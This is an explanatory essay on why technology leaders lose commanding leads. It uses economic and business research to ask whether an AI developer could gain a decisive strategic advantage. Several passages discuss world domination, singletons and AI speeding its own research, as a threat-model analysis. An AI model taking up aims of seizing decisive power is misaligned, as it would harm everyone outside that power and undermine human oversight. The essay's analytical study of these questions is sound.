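# How Technology Leaders Lose Commanding Leads, and What It Implies for a Decisive Advantage in AI

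## What counts as a lead, a squandered lead and a decisive advantage

Firms that lead a technology often lose first place, some through their own mistakes. Economists and historians have studied such cases for decades, in industries from chips and computers to aircraft. Their findings now bear on artificial intelligence (AI). If one company is well ahead of all others in AI and its systems keep improving, will it blunder and fall back before its lead grows large enough to let it dominate everyone else?

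The answer depends partly on what these terms mean. A company can be ahead in one sense and behind in another, and it can lose a lead without making a mistake. A company with most of the customers in its market may still be far from dominating the world.

### Three measures of a lead

A lead is the distance between the best actor and the next best. One can measure it in capability (how much better the leader's product performs), in time (how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level) or in market share (how much more of buyers' money or attention the leader gets). A lead in time is also called a clock-time lead. A lead in capability often comes from an idea lead, which is the number of useful discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks.

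Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have an AI system. Alder's can do 400 of the 1,000 tasks on a test, and Birch's can do 300. Birch is adding 20 tasks a month, so at that pace it needs five months to reach Alder's current level. Alder therefore leads by 100 tasks and by five months, but it is far behind in market share, because Birch's system comes with most new phones and has two thirds of all users. A year later, Alder's system can do 900 tasks and Birch's can do 750. Progress has sped up at both companies, and Birch now adds 75 tasks a month. Alder's lead in capability has grown from 100 tasks to 150, while its clock-time lead has shrunk from five months to two. Whether Alder is pulling away or Birch is catching up depends on which of these two measures an analyst uses.

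The real companies are about as hard to rank. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had scored a record 174. Two weeks later, the commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were level at 174, but that Anthropic had more revenue, at a yearly rate of $81 billion against OpenAI's roughly $70 billion. A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that an earlier OpenAI model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's best model of the time in software.

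Market share likewise depends on which market is measured. According to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Anthropic takes 55% of business spending on direct access to language models, close to double OpenAI's share, while OpenAI's ChatGPT still dominates among consumers. A lead can also be measured in time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, though the gap could well be different in other fields.

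Capability and time matter more than market share to the question of domination, since a firm can have most of the customers for a product that gives it little power over anyone. But much of the business record concerns market share, and a firm can lose its customers while its engineers are still the best in the industry. Evidence that market leaders often lose first place is therefore a weaker guide to leads in capability than it looks.

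### Four ways to lose a lead

A leader can lose first place through its own error, through diffusion, through a rival's better work or through chance.

An error is an avoidable choice that causes the leader to lose its position. Pejic accuses OpenAI of making one by putting retail users ahead of businesses, which turned out to be the source of Anthropic's larger revenue.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to others by copying, trade, hiring, publication or theft. It can erode a firm's lead even if the firm makes no mistakes. In the essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND attributes the end of Britain's monopoly in machinery and of America's dominance in semiconductors to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. AI companies try hard to slow diffusion. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic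 in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster.

Sometimes a follower does better work and finds something the leader did not have. The Chinese lab DeepSeek is a possible case. In January 2025, while American export controls limited its access to chips, it released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma attributes this to gains in efficiency rather than more computing power. That explanation does not require the American labs to have made a mistake.

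Chance covers events that no competitor controlled, such as a war or a swing in the capital markets. Pejic describes Anthropic and OpenAI, before Anthropic went public, as one bear market away from falling behind. A company that lost its lead this way would have been unlucky rather than foolish, although a more cautious one might have raised money earlier.

The causes are often mixed. If spies steal a leading model despite the best security anyone knew how to build, the loss is a case of diffusion, but it is at least partly error if managers had refused to pay for better protection that the company's own engineers requested. Sorting cases this way, even roughly, is useful because the causes may not carry over to AI in the same proportions. Secrecy, for instance, can slow diffusion but can't correct a board's decision to back the wrong product.

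### When a lead counts as squandered

A squandered lead is one that the leader lost mainly through its own avoidable choices, when better choices were open to it at the time. Hindsight makes this charge too easy to bring, because almost every firm that fell behind did something different from what the winner did. A reasonable test has three parts:

1. The lead was real, and an observer could have measured it at the time.
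2. A better choice was open to the leader, and somebody argued for it then.
3. The lead would probably have lasted if the leader had made that choice.

Requiring a measurable lead excludes firms that were merely famous, or that had a promising prototype but no evidence that it was better than anyone else's. Requiring that someone argued for the better option at the time is the main guard against hindsight. A memo from an engineer or a dissenting vote on the board shows that people inside the firm could see the better option with the information they had. A lack of such evidence should lower confidence that they could see it, but doesn't prove that they couldn't, because people often keep quiet.

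Whether the lead would have lasted is the hardest part to establish. The best evidence is usually a similar firm that made the other choice and stayed ahead. No lead lasts for ever, so "lasted" here means something like "held for years longer than it did". For AI, the relevant period is the time before a lead becomes decisive, which could be much shorter than the decades over which industrial leaders rose and fell.

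Pejic's charge that OpenAI squandered its lead shows how much evidence the test requires. ChatGPT still dominates the consumer market, so any lead OpenAI lost must have been in sales to businesses, and one would first have to show that it was ahead there. Selling to businesses was plainly an option, because Anthropic was doing it. But Pejic's column dates from December 2026, so it is not evidence that anyone inside OpenAI argued for that option when it mattered. It is also unclear whether a different choice would have kept OpenAI ahead. Anthropic's strength in software engineering might have won over many business customers anyway, and Pejic attributes much of Google's strength to its chips, cloud business and many ways of reaching users, which OpenAI could not have matched by pursuing different customers. "Squandered" may still be the right word, but showing that would require evidence from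 the time.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma's full report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, 2026). According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its capability lead over other projects becomes big enough. It might then use the advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency for the whole world, strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

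A decisive strategic advantage requires far more than market dominance. A dominant firm still lives under a government that can tax it, break it up or take it over. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the chapter with Grace's readers, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. A dominant firm's rivals can also catch up by making a better product, whereas the holder of a decisive strategic advantage can prevent others from catching up. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may take much more than the ability to destroy, because it may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 also might not be enough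 today.

Even overwhelming capability would not be enough on its own for a decisive strategic advantage. Grace gives the example of an AI program whose copies can together do more than the rest of humanity. If different companies and governments control different copies, nobody has that advantage. Grace adds that new technologies usually end up spread out in this way.

Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a position between dominating a market and dominating the world. A country or bloc has this advantage when its lead in AI reinforces itself through the economy, so that gaps in productivity and income keep widening and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. Sytsma measures it by income rather than military power, and the term refers to the capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to.

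Bostrom likewise separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* rejects that separation. It counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor has the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Pimpale's closest historical parallel is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths. Under Pimpale's definition, the United States had no decisive strategic advantage because it lacked the will. Under Bostrom's, the answer depends on whether it could have won, which is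 doubtful. One of Grace's readers pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

Bostrom's definition is more useful for studying blunders, because a leader that could dominate the world but chooses not to has not lost its lead through error. It may still hold the advantage when someone less scrupulous takes charge.

### Two opposing expectations

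One view holds that a decisive advantage in AI is unlikely because leaders usually stumble, but one leader's failure does not stop another from gaining that advantage. In support of the view, Sytsma writes that history's commanding technological leads have always eroded. Christiano made a related argument in 2014. He said that new technologies typically spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime coalition, and that a small group that is ahead will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is enormous. In the historical cases that Bostrom considered, the leading project was only a few months to a few years ahead of the next. With a lead that small, a bad product decision or a failed training run (the long computation that produces a new model) might be enough to lose first place. But first place usually then passes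 to somebody else, who may succeed where the old leader failed. Errors alone would therefore prevent domination only if each leader in turn made them before gaining a decisive advantage.

The opposing view is that leads in AI compound, so the business record is misleading. AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, whereas a phone maker's phones did not design the next phone. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's researchers credited much of the gain to AI itself. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's figures to calculate that AI was multiplying the company's pace of progress by 1.7. Sytsma simulated two competing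 blocs under 4,000 combinations of assumptions, and between 40% and 60% of the runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing. In 96% of those runs, better AI was directly speeding up further AI progress. This is decent evidence that a lead in AI could compound, but the model assumes that the leader can deploy its systems reliably and leaves out misuse and loss of control, so it excludes several mistakes that might make a real leader lose its position. Feedback also does not stop diffusion. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, but they also think that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system.

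## How often market leaders lose first place

Sytsma writes that every commanding lead in history eroded, but how long that took also matters. Economists and marketing researchers have found that market leaders last anywhere from under four years for personal computer products to several decades for some consumer brands. Nearly all of these figures describe market share rather than capability.

### Why equal rivals produce long reigns

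Whether 20 years is a long time to lead a market depends on what it is compared with. Followers of the business historian Alfred Chandler, who expected leading firms to build capabilities that keep them ahead, would call it long, while followers of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who expected new firms with better products to keep displacing old ones, would call it short. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, proposed a neutral benchmark: how long leaders would last if neither tendency existed and market shares moved by chance.

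The benchmark is a random walk, in which the gap between the leader and the runner-up grows or shrinks by a random amount each year, regardless of how it changed in earlier years. If the gap narrows this year, it is no more likely to narrow again next year than to widen.

Gaps like this close much more slowly than most people expect. If one of two equally able firms starts three points ahead, and a coin toss each year widens or narrows the gap by one point, it takes 19 years for the runner-up to have a 50% chance of having drawn level at least once. With a six-point lead, it takes nearly 80 years, because the time grows roughly with the square of the gap. A firm can therefore stay in first place for a generation even if it is no better than its rival.

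Sutton tested the benchmark on 45 narrowly defined Japanese manufacturing industries, including beer, margarine and cash registers, over about 23 years from the mid-1970s. Mergers between leading firms were rare in Japan, so leaders seldom changed just because one firm bought another. The test had three steps:

1. Sutton measured how much market shares move in a year. Large firms' shares moved by more points than small firms' shares, and the variance of the yearly change rose in proportion to the share. A firm with 40% of the market therefore had typical swings twice as large as a firm with 10%.
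2. Taking the square root of each share removes this pattern, so that firms of every size have yearly movements of about the same size. The gap is then √m₁ − √m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the shares of the leader and the runner-up in percent. In the same industry, a leader with 36% against 25% is exactly as safe as one with 16% against 9%, because the gap is 1 in both cases.
3. Sutton simulated the random walk many times for each industry, drawing the yearly movements from that industry's own history. Adding up the industries' chances of a change at the top gave the number of changes to expect.

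The benchmark predicted that 14.7 of the 45 runners-up would have overtaken the leader after 15 years, but only 11 had. Leadership therefore lasted somewhat longer than chance implies, but the evidence is fairly weak because 11 is within the range of 9.4 to 18.9 that contained 95% of simulated outcomes. Sutton ran the comparison from four different starting years, and the actual count fell outside the expected range for two of them.

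A second test used the 18 industries in which the top two firms had already changed places once. If the two firms were equally able from then on, they had an even chance of changing places again in the second half of the remaining years, so nine industries should have seen such a change. Only five did, and a result that low has about a 5% probability under that assumption. This suggests that a firm that pulls ahead often has a real advantage.

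In the published version of the study, Sutton (2007) concluded only that "at least some industries" show longer leadership than the benchmark. The individual industries differed too much for a stronger claim. Margarine makers constantly introduced new varieties, but their market shares barely moved because rivals immediately copied every success. In cash registers, electronic machines and then computer networks replaced the older technology, and shares swung wildly as one firm after another gained a technical edge. Technology also changed quickly in pocket calculators, but the top two firms both spent more on innovation and pulled away from everyone else. The speed of technical change was therefore not enough to predict whether an industry's leader would lose first place.

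### Consumer brands since 1921

*Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) identified the leading brand in 125 American consumer product categories at seven dates between 1921 and 2010. The time it took for half of the leaders to lose first place ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. Brands led for longer than average in food and household supplies, and for less time than average in clothing and durable goods. Leadership was also substantially less persistent in recent eras than in earlier ones.

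Former leaders rarely regained first place. *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that 330 of 500 leaders kept first place from one date to the next. A former leader regained it in 18 cases, or about 4% of the total. This percentage makes comebacks look rarer than they were because it includes the cases in which the leader kept first place. In the 170 cases where the leader changed, a former leader took over about 11% of the time.

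The seven dates were also up to 41 years apart, so comparing them misses any changes in between. The researchers therefore examined quarterly sales in 883 categories from 2003 to 2008, according to *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership* in the magazine strategy+business. They found 1,004 cases in which a brand regained first place within three quarters of losing it. These brief losses were common, and some may have resulted only from a rival's temporary discount. The researchers found only 219 recoveries in the next 13 quarters, so a brand that did not recover within a year seldom recovered at all.

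The sample has a gap that matters for technology, because the researchers dropped products whose popularity had collapsed, such as typewriters and fountain pens. The leading typewriter maker could have kept first place to the end and still lost nearly all its business to computers, and that would not count as a loss in these figures.

In the Tuck School of Business interview *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, Golder said that, as a rule of thumb, a leader in a mature market can expect to stay in first place for 11 to 16 years, and that the period is shorter for technology products.

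### Turning survival into a hazard rate

These results are easier to compare as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance, per year, that a leader that is still ahead loses its lead. The Tuck School of Business article reports that 95% of leading brands keep first place from one year to the next, which is a hazard rate of 5%. If the rate never changes, the proportion of leaders still in first place after n years is 0.95ⁿ. Half are gone when 0.95ⁿ = 0.5, so

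n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

If a leader had a constant 5% chance of losing first place each year, half of all leaders would lose it within about 13.5 years, and about 36% would still lead after 20 years. The 13.5-year figure falls in the middle of Golder's range for mature markets. If half of all leaders instead lost first place within 12 years, the annual chance would be about 5.6%, and if that took 52 years, it would be about 1.3%.

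A constant hazard rate is convenient to assume but probably wrong. In Sutton's random walk, a leader that is barely ahead is much more likely to lose first place than one that is far ahead. Risk also differs between industries, and averaging across them distorts the forecast. Suppose half of all leaders face an annual hazard rate of 1% and the other half face 9%. The average in the first year is 5%, and if it stayed there, half the leaders would fall within about 13.5 years. It actually takes about 19 years, because the vulnerable leaders tend to fall first and the average risk among the rest declines each year. An average rate can therefore be badly wrong for an individual leader, especially in an industry as new as AI.

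### Being first is a weak kind of lead

A firm can also lead by being the first to sell a new kind of product, but *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) found that such leads were fragile. It studied 50 product categories and had enough information to identify the pioneer in 36 of them. By about 1990, 47% of those pioneers had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under the original brand name, and only four (11%) were still market leaders. In the categories that began after the Second World War, pioneers led for a median of five years, often while the market was still tiny.

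Earlier researchers had reached much more favorable conclusions about pioneers, largely because of how they collected their data. They surveyed surviving firms, which left out every pioneer that had failed, and they let firms report whether they had been pioneers. In one large database, 52% of businesses said they had been among the pioneers of their market. Golder and Tellis instead relied on articles and books written close to the time of each event. In 1959, for example, *Business Week* reported that Xerox, which many people think of as the pioneer of office copying, was entering a field that already had about 30 manufacturers.

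Firms that led once a market began to grow quickly, which Golder and Tellis call early leaders, did far better than pioneers. They entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, and 53% still led when the study ended. Golder and Tellis attribute this to the early leaders' willingness to commit large resources to building the market, although the study did not measure how well the firms were managed. The distinction between pioneers and early leaders matters when judging stories of lost leads. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, and IBM came to dominate the market after entering in 1981, but MITS lost only a head start in a market that had hardly existed.

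Pioneers also had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology, according to *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories. A large base of users did not reliably protect them. *First In, First Out* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004), a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, found that pioneers generally survived for less time in markets with network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Radical and technology-intensive products were exceptions.

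### Shorter reigns in high technology

The best direct measurement for high technology comes from *Does Quality Win* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009), which studied 19 markets for personal computer products and services, mostly software, in the 1980s and 1990s. Market leaders lasted 3.8 years on average, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Quality Drives the Rise and Fall of High-Tech Products*. The average ranged from 5.5 years in operating systems to two years in web browsers, and ten of the 19 markets changed leader more than once.

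An average reign of 3.8 years implies that a leader had about a 26% chance of losing first place each year, roughly five times the rate for consumer brands. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, because the data for some markets cover only a few years (1991 to 1994 for image-management software), too short to capture a long reign in full. Even so, the difference is large. A leader with a 26% annual risk has a 55% chance of keeping first place for two years, compared with 90% at the consumer-brand rate of 5%.

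Most of these leaders seem to have lost to better products. Tellis and colleagues scored quality from reviews in computer magazines and found that changes in market leadership closely followed changes in which product had the best reviews. Summarizing the research later, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) reported that better entrants came to dominate within three to five years of entering. Ratchford (2009), in a commentary called *Quality May Not Win*, was nevertheless persuaded by the evidence that better software generally wins after a short lag. These findings don't show whether the old leader made a mistake, such as neglecting an improvement that its own engineers wanted to make.

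A popular explanation for why market leaders soon lose first place is that established firms rarely introduce the next technology. Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse*, pointed out that the evidence for this came from anecdotes and case studies of specialised products. Their broader sample covered 53 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products, going back to the 19th century. Each used a substantially different core technology and gave buyers much greater benefits than the previous product. Incumbents, defined as firms that had sold the previous generation of the product, introduced 47% of these innovations. Their share was 27% before the Second World War and 74% afterwards.

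The post-war figure is strong evidence against the view that established firms are bound to miss the next technology. Chandy and Tellis tentatively suggest that large firms became more innovative after the war by splitting into autonomous divisions. The Japanese watchmaker Hattori-Seiko had two of its divisions compete to develop a quartz watch, and in 1969 it became the first company to sell one. But an incumbent in this study could be any firm that sold the older product, including one in fifth place. A firm that introduces a new technology also does not always come to lead the market for it. Incumbents as a group could therefore have introduced most of the new products while individual leaders kept losing first place.

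Some evidence suggests that large firms in general have become harder to displace. In *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021), Bessen, Denk and colleagues measured how often one of the four largest American firms in an industry drops out of the top four within four years. This turnover rose until about 2000, as Michel notes in a summary of the research, and then fell sharply. Bessen and colleagues think the main cause of the decline was the software that leading firms such as Amazon and Walmart develop for their own use, which smaller rivals struggle to match. They found no similar link with mergers or lobbying.

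This can be true even if recent leaders have shorter reigns, as Golder, Irwin and Mitra found, because a firm that slips from first place to third is still in the top four. A brand can also lose first place to another brand from the same company, as when Procter & Gamble's Tide overtook the company's older detergent, Dreft.

### What the rates leave out

None of these studies recorded whether the leaders caused their own fall. Golder told the Tuck School of Business that losing leadership is "not just a random event", and suggested that a firm may be slipping, a competitor may be doing something right, or consumers' tastes may have changed. Only the first of these is clearly the leader's fault. In Sutton's results, leaders in the Japanese industries fell no more often than chance predicts, so the number of falls is no evidence that leaders are especially prone to blunders. But a random walk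 only describes how market shares move, and a mistake could have caused any of those movements. When Asahi introduced a dry beer in the 1980s, other Japanese brewers were slow to respond, and Asahi rose from fourth place to second. This counts as a random movement in the statistics, although the other brewers may well have considered their slow response a mistake.

Testing whether an error causes firms to lose their leads requires comparing leaders that made the error with leaders that did not. Stories of famous failures cannot provide this comparison because they cover only leaders that fell. Suppose 100 leaders face a new technology. Forty ignore it, 60 adopt it, and a quarter of each group loses first place, so ignoring the technology makes no difference. A historian who studied only the fallen leaders would still find ten that had ignored it, enough to make a persuasive case that this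 caused their fall, and would miss the 30 that ignored it and kept first place. Case histories of fallen chipmakers and aircraft makers are as open to this selection bias as any others.

Selection can also make leaders look more durable than they are. In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* reported that 19 of 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 were still first. Golder and Tellis note that the list covered a select group of categories with unusually stable market shares. Its implied hazard rate is less than 0.5% a year, about a tenth of the rate for leading brands in general.

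Another problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once it is known. Golder and Tellis quote descriptions of Howard Johnson's from the magazine *Financial World* in the 1960s, which called it the "world's biggest chain of highway restaurants" and the industry's "most strongly entrenched factor and highest quality investment". Readers today would probably guess that these described McDonald's. Anyone who knows that Howard Johnson's lost its lead can easily list what it should have done differently, but these descriptions from the time show no sign of a mistake.

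## Why leaders delay the technology that replaces their own

Leaders that see the next technology coming are sometimes slow to respond because they are complacent. But they can also have a sound financial reason to delay, because the new product would take sales from one that already earns them a profit. Economists have worked out when a well-informed leader would delay for this reason. The most detailed evidence on how much it matters comes from the hard disk drive industry, which also inspired the best-known theory of how leaders fall.

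### What a leader gains and loses by innovating

Suppose a leader earns $10 million a year from its current product and would earn $12 million with a new technology. One other firm, an entrant with no sales yet, could also introduce it. The two firms' yearly profits, in millions of dollars, depend on who gets there first:

| Who introduces the technology | Leader earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
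| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| The leader | 12 | 0 |
| The entrant | 4 | 5 |

If the entrant poses no threat, the leader gains only $2 million a year by innovating, because $3 million of the new product's $5 million profit replaces profit it already had. The entrant has no existing profit to replace, so it would gain the full $5 million. If developing the technology costs the equivalent of $4 million a year, only the entrant would profit from doing so. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difference in 1962 and called it the replacement effect.

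In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed to an opposing force, preemption, which means innovating to keep a rival out. If the entrant is certain to introduce the technology unless the leader does, the leader can no longer count on its $10 million a year. It will earn $12 million if it introduces the technology and $4 million if the entrant does, so it stands to lose $8 million a year by letting the entrant win. The entrant stands to gain only $5 million, so the leader should be willing to outspend it. Wu (2011) explains in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry* that an entrant would have to compete with the old product, whereas the leader could sell both products without competition. In the example, competition cuts the firms' combined profit from $12 million to $9 million, and that $3 million difference is how much more the leader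 can afford to spend than the entrant.

Most threats are neither absent nor certain. If p is the chance that the entrant will introduce the technology when the leader doesn't, the leader's yearly gain from innovating is

12 − [4p + 10(1 − p)] = 2 + 6p.

When innovating costs $4 million, it pays only if p is above one third. A leader that puts the chance at 20% will wait, while an otherwise identical leader that puts it at 50% will go ahead. If the entrant then arrives, the leader that waited will look foolish, even though 20% may have been a reasonable estimate.

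Preemption also works only if moving first keeps the entrant out, for example because the leader gets a patent. Suppose the entrant comes in anyway, and the leader earns $6 million a year with the new technology and $4 million without it. Innovating is again worth only $2 million a year, even though entry is certain. Wu adds that an entrant may outspend the leader when firms race to develop a technology and research spending determines how soon one of them succeeds. A firm that earns $10 million a year while the race goes on has less reason to hurry than a firm that earns nothing.

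Theory alone therefore can't settle which force is stronger. In a preliminary paper, Bao and Eeckhout (2023) estimate that large firms have invested too much in innovation since the 2000s to deter entry, and that the resulting market power cost more than 15% of total output in 2019. The 15% figure depends heavily on their model. Preemption might also help explain why incumbents introduced most of the post-war innovations that Chandy and Tellis studied.

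### Coasting

A leader that is far ahead has another reason to slow down, because more research may do little to protect its lead. Coasting means cutting research because the savings outweigh the added risk that a rival will catch up.

Suppose a leader earns $10 million a year before research costs for as long as it stays ahead, and nothing afterwards. It discounts future profits by 10% a year, and its hazard rate is h. In millions of dollars, its lead is worth

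(10 − yearly research spending) / (0.10 + h).

Suppose that while the leader is far ahead, spending $3 million a year on research keeps the hazard rate at 2%, and spending only $1 million raises it to 4%. The lead is then worth 7/0.12, or about $58 million, with the higher spending and 9/0.14, or about $64 million, with the lower. The leader does better to spend less, although this halves the average time before it loses first place from 50 years to 25. Now suppose a rival has drawn close, so that the hazard rate is 10% if the leader spends $3 million and 30% if it spends $1 million. The lead is worth $35 million with the higher spending and $22.5 million with the lower, so the leader should return to spending $3 million. For simplicity, the example treats each hazard rate as permanent. In practice the gap would shrink while the leader spent less, and the leader would have to judge when to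 increase spending again.

Economists' models produce several versions of this pattern. Wu summarises a 2005 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which a very competitive market can settle into a state with one leader, one follower and little innovation. The follower has little reason to catch up, because two equal firms would compete away most of the profit. Cabral, in *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets*, finds that, under some conditions, a wider gap between a giant and a small rival reduces incremental innovation but increases disruptive innovation. Such a leader might be fairly safe from gradual catch-up but still exposed to a product that changes the market.

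The evidence that leaders slow their innovation is mixed. Wu compared disk drive makers between 2005 and 2010 and found that firms whose drives had above-median capacity raised that capacity by more per quarter than the rest. For desktop drives, the leading firms gained an average of 124 gigabytes, compared with 99 for the others. The quarterly figures varied so much that chance could explain the difference, but they don't show leaders slowing down. Wu also cites Goettler and Gordon, who estimated that a monopolist in microprocessors would innovate more than two competing firms because it could keep more of the resulting profit.

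Leaders are most tempted to coast when their lead is large, which is also when a leader in AI might be closest to a decisive advantage. But if an AI developer's systems help with its own research, cutting research now would also slow its later progress, which would give it a reason not to coast that most firms lack.

### Waiting for the new technology to mature

A leader that lets a rival take its customers may be following a sensible plan. *Disruptive Timing* models an entrant that chooses when to introduce a new technology and an incumbent that chooses whether and when to switch to it. Switching costs money and makes what the incumbent has learned about the old technology useless. If the new technology is immature, the incumbent may do best to wait while the technology improves, even though it loses market share and would probably appear to be failing in the meantime. The incumbent then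 switches, and the two firms divide the market.

In some versions of the model, the entrant can also gain by holding back or entering early, because either makes it harder for the incumbent to justify a response. The incumbent can then lose the market without making a mistake.

### How to recognise complacency

Complacency, in the strict sense, is a false belief that the lead is safe. In the coasting example, a leader would be complacent if it cut research because it thought its hazard rate would be 4% when its evidence pointed to 30%. From outside, this looks the same as coasting, because in both cases the research budget falls and a rival may take first place.

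The best way to tell a coasting leader from a complacent one is to read what its managers wrote at the time. If the firm was coasting, those papers should include realistic forecasts of rivals' progress and some estimate of the profit at risk. If it was complacent, the forecasts will be missing or much more optimistic than those of well-informed outsiders. A coasting leader should also spend more as soon as a rival closes in, while a complacent one is likely to carry on until customers leave. Because a coasting leader knows it is taking a risk, it also has reason to buy cheap insurance, such as a working prototype or a stake in a start-up. Losing first place is weak evidence of complacency by itself, because some leaders that coast for good reasons will be unlucky.

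Some incumbents do seem to have misjudged the new technology. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), King and Baatartogtokh interviewed experts on dozens of industries that had changed technology. A historian of publishing told them that managers of photo-offset printing companies had doubted digital printing would ever be fast or good enough to compete. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef because it was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed. According to an industry historian, they later admitted they had been badly wrong. Hindsight may have coloured such admissions, as well as accounts of better-known cases such as Intel's neglect of mobile chips and Google's caution with chatbots.

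### Hard disk drives

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, makers of hard disk drives moved from 14-inch disks to 8-inch, 5.25-inch, 3.5-inch and then 2.5-inch disks. New firms usually became prominent with each new size, and many of the old ones disappeared.

In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen (1993) traced this delay to the leaders' attention to their best customers. The leaders were good at developing the new components those customers needed, but smaller drives at first suited other buyers. Mainframe makers used 14-inch drives, for example, while minicomputer makers bought the 8-inch ones. The leaders neglected these new markets, and entrants took them. The smaller drives then improved so quickly that they could also serve the leaders' own customers, and most of the large integrated firms that had established the industry eventually left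 it.

Christensen also considered whether the leaders' engineers were stuck in old ways of thinking. If they were, their drives should have performed worse than entrants' drives built from equally good components. He found no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the leaders' problem was which drives they chose to make and when.

Seagate is the most famous example. It led in 5.25-inch drives for personal computers, but by 1988 it was losing sales to 3.5-inch drives and its revenue was stagnating. In 1989 it bought Control Data's disk drive business, which most observers credited with saving the company. By 1993 it was a weak third in the personal computer market, behind Conner Peripherals and Quantum. Quantum had nearly failed after missing the 5.25-inch generation. As its revenue collapsed in 1986 and 1987, it absorbed Plus Development, a partly owned subsidiary that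 made 3.5-inch drives, and put Plus's executives in charge. It also cancelled its arrangements for making the older sizes. By then Quantum had little profit left to protect, so the replacement effect gave it no reason to wait.

Christensen's account doesn't separate the replacement effect from other causes of delay, such as bureaucracy or high development costs. The economist Mitsuru Igami (2013), in a draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to do so with yearly trade reports on 178 firms. Over all five sizes, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted a new one, and those that did were about two years later than entrants. Igami then concentrated on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, because both sizes served desktop computers and competed directly. The analysis had four steps:

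1. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would replace one size with the other. This showed how much of an incumbent's existing business a new drive would take.
2. From these estimates, Igami calculated what a firm would earn each year with any given number of rivals making old drives, new drives or both.
3. Igami inferred the cost of adopting the new size from what firms did. The estimated costs were those that best accounted for which firms adopted it, waited or left the industry each year.
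4. Finally, Igami simulated the industry again with incumbents that ignored the damage to their existing sales, and checked how much of the gap between incumbents and entrants disappeared.

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) concluded that the threat to incumbents' existing products explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. Incumbents lagged even though they had strong reasons to preempt rivals and a substantial cost advantage over entrants. The cost advantage is evidence against the popular view that established firms are slow mainly because they are large and bureaucratic. This evidence is not conclusive, because an entrant's costs include setting up in the industry as well as developing a disk drive. Entrants may still have been better at innovation itself, as Igami acknowledged in an earlier draft.

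The worked example suggests that preemption was not enough because many firms could make 3.5-inch drives, so no incumbent could keep the others out by moving first. The draft estimates that an incumbent's yearly chance of adopting the new size rose to 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and another entrant could expect little profit. An incumbent that did nothing in 1990 may have looked complacent when it was actually too late to profit from adopting.

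Igami assumes that every firm correctly foresaw how demand and costs would develop, so the method can't show directly whether some incumbents underestimated the smaller drives, and it might wrongly attribute some of their mistakes to incentives. The result is good evidence that incentives alone could have caused much of the delay, but it doesn't rule out complacency.

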